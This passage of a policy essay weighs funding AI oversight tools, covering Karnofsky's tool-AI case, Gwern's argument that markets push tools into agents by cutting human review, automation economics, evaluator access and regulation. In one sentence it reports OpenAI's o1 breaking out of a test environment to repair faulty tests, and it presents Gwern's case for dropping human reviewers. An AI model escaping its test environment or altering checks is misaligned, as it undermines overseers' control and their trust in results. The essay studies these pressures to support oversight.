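The best and worst results differ by 14 months. The tool's own acceleration accounts for 11 of those and the spillover for 3. That acceleration depends on how long others would have taken to build the tool. If companies would have needed 20 months and the grant delivers it in 6, the funder saves 14 months. If companies would have needed only 9, the same grant to the same researchers saves 3. The result in this example therefore depends most on what companies would have done without the grant. ARIA's programme director changed his mind about this question in 2025, when he cancelled an £18 million competition.

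Projects also fail, and a failed project can still publish methods that help people build agents. If *q* is the chance that the tool works, and the spillover happens either way, the average gain is *qA − S*, so the grant is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *S/A*. If *A* is 14 months and *S* is 1 month, the chance of success must be above about 7 per cent. If *S* rises to 4 months, it must be above about 29 per cent. If *A* is 3 months and *S* is 4, the grant is not worthwhile even if the tool is certain to work.

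A gain can also be too small to matter. If agents would otherwise have arrived two years before the tool, a gain of 13 months still leaves the tool 11 months behind. A tool that arrives six months before the agents is also too late if the people who need it take a year to adopt it.

The spillover objection partly conflicts with the objection about money. When companies invest more than $2 billion a day, a $10 million grant can hardly speed up autonomous systems by paying for more of the same work. It would have to produce an idea that companies had missed and could use at once. That can happen, as it did when Xerox and Apple took up ideas from ARPA's contractors. The risk is highest for research on general methods.

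### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

A funder might hope to make autonomous agents unnecessary by offering people excellent tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

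Karnofsky described such software as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would best achieve some result, given the available data. A tool then explains the answer to its user, including the likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. He observed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software. He concluded that an advanced AI running as a tool could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, and he expected most advanced AI to take this form.

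The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect the opposite. The first is economic. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, and as machines improve, the slowest part is increasingly the person. If an AI takes *t* hours over a task, becomes *k* times faster, and a person needs *h* hours to review the result, the total time is:

*T = t/k + h*

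Suppose the AI takes nine hours to do a task and the reviewer takes one hour to check it. Dropping the reviewer saves only a tenth of the time. If the AI then becomes 100 times faster, the total falls to 1.09 hours, and the review takes up 92 per cent of that. Dropping the reviewer would then make the process about 12 times faster, so a company that keeps one is at a serious disadvantage.

Gwern finds this pattern in "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. System administrators automate their work in a similar way. One wrote in reply to Karnofsky that he first wrote a program to answer a question and, once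 its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern's second reason is that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent as well as quicker, because an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to give advice. That holds only if the agent has had enough experience to learn when action is unhelpful. The comparison also covers only task performance and leaves out the damage an agent may do while learning.

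The development of language models only partly supports this second reason. Much of their ability came from predicting stored text, with no freedom to act. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which was trained this way, could imitate an agent. This weakens Karnofsky's case too, because a company that can easily separate calculation from action can rejoin them just as easily. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, adds that an AI asked for the best plan will consider all its user's resources, including the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

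The market has largely confirmed Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agent-like because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that training for effectiveness produces initiative nobody requested, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to repair some faulty tests. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered an intermediate picture, in which very capable AI consists of many services for particular tasks rather than one agent with its own goals. Companies could still connect these services into a system that acts for long periods, but people could inspect the work at the connections.

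Competition therefore makes tools meant to be used instead of agents a poor bet for a funder. Tools for overseeing agents are a better bet, because the need for them grows as agents spread. In the example above, software that cut the review from an hour to 15 minutes would reduce the total time from 1.09 hours to 0.34. Companies will probably pay for such software themselves because it saves time, but they have less reason to pay for a slower check that finds more faults, or for one that helps an outsider. A grant is more likely to make a difference for those kinds of checks.

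### Why markets might favour automation

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to automate. A professor who needs a project for a student can pick a task people already do, since their doing it proves that it is possible and useful. A manager can use a machine for one step of a job and easily measure the saving, whereas inventing a new kind of work means reorganising the firm. Heilmeier's questions at ARPA favoured narrow tasks for a similar reason.

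Governments add to the bias through taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporation tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. In 2021 the top federal rate on wages was 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would tax wages at the same rate as capital gains or a lower one, support training, and replace Turing's imitation game with benchmarks for what people and machines can do together.

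The "trap" in his title is political, because workers whom employers can replace lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the wealth that machines create. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the related argument that societies can choose the direction of technical change. In education, for example, Acemoglu says developers are working on automatic grading when they could be helping teachers adapt lessons to each student.

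Brynjolfsson says that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. This complicates the argument, because markets evidently produced a lot of augmentation without anyone steering them towards it. His claim that markets now favor automation rests on more recent evidence, such as the fall in real wages for Americans with only a high school education and the widening tax gap since 1986.

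Other economists question the distinction. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that a machine that automates one person's skill can augment many other people. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to learn the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do similar work.

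Their model has a job made up of two tasks, one of which only specialists do well. Firms at first hire only specialists. An AI then takes over the difficult task at a cost of *c* per unit, and dividing the job between person and machine wastes a share *β* of the output. Each worker has two hours to sell and ends up earning:

*2(1 − β)(1 − c)*

With illustrative values of 0.4 for *β* and 0.3 for *c*, that comes to 0.84. If anybody can earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere, then before the machine non-specialists made 0.6 and specialists made between 0.6 and 1. Most workers therefore gain from a machine built to replace specialists, while the best-paid specialists lose. This result depends on having many non-specialists, because wages can fall if every worker is a specialist.

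Kausik (2022), in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, raises a different objection, that regulating automation would move the work abroad. He would let automation proceed and give all workers a stake in the stock market. He asserts that work would move but doesn't test it. The objection is also stronger against taxing or restricting automation than against funding oversight tools, since a grant gives nobody a reason to leave the country.

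These economists all write about wages and power, so their dispute cannot settle whether markets produce enough oversight. But a funder can use Agrawal and colleagues' advice to judge a technology by its results, regardless of whether its designers meant to automate or augment. For an oversight tool, that means measuring how many more serious errors people catch with it.

The strongest economic case for funding oversight is that companies do not bear all the costs of their failures. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million and would save the company that installs it $4 million in expected losses and everyone else $20 million. The company will not buy it, although it is worth $24 million in total. A grant of a little over $6 million would change the company's decision, and so would a law that made the company pay for the harm to others.

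### Buying, adopting, inspecting and regulating

Grants pay for tools to be made, but whether anybody uses them depends on other policies, such as procurement. In the 1950s, a single Air Force order created a market for numerically controlled machine tools. The American government is a much less important customer for AI than it was for those tools. In 2024 it awarded about $810 million in AI contracts and similar agreements, according to Stanford HAI, and 74 per cent of that came from the Defense Department. The department's share of AI research grants was only about 2 per cent, so it now influences AI far more by buying products than by supporting open research.

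A government can still set conditions on the AI it buys. It could require every AI agent that handles benefit claims or military logistics to keep a record that an outside inspector can read. American states may find this especially useful. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, but it left states free to decide how their own agencies buy AI.

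Getting a tool adopted takes money beyond the cost of developing it. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that for each dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine on training and related investments in people. Companies tend to spend too little on training because workers can take their new skills to a competitor. If a funder pays for a monitoring tool but leaves a hospital or court to pay for these investments, the tool may go unused, as ALPAC's translation aids did in the United States. Paying for one institution to use an existing tool properly could improve oversight more than paying for another prototype, and would probably speed up autonomous systems less.

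Outside evaluators need access more than they need money, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Companies have begun to offer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements make grants to evaluators more valuable, because a tool for inspecting models is of limited use to someone who can see only a public chatbot. But the arrangements depend on each company's continued consent, which a grant cannot secure.

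Companies can write standards too. In September 2026 THE Journal reported, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that Microsoft had published draft rules for its own models. The rules put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. Gwern's economic argument would lead us to expect the opposite. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules will mean more if outsiders can test whether the models follow them. A funder could pay for those tests now, before Microsoft settles the final wording.

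Laws can create demand for safety tools without relying on companies' goodwill. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Since August 2025 the European Union has required providers of general-purpose models to assess risks and publish information about their systems. Companies that must assess a risk have a reason to buy tools that measure it, though they may choose the cheapest ones that satisfy the regulator. Some charitable funders already hope to change the law. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists liability laws and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

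A legislature can require a whole industry to adopt a test, which no grant can do. But requiring a test for deception isn't useful until the test works, and even then legislators may take years to agree on it. A grant can fund the test, and a trial to measure how often it is wrong, before legislators have to vote.
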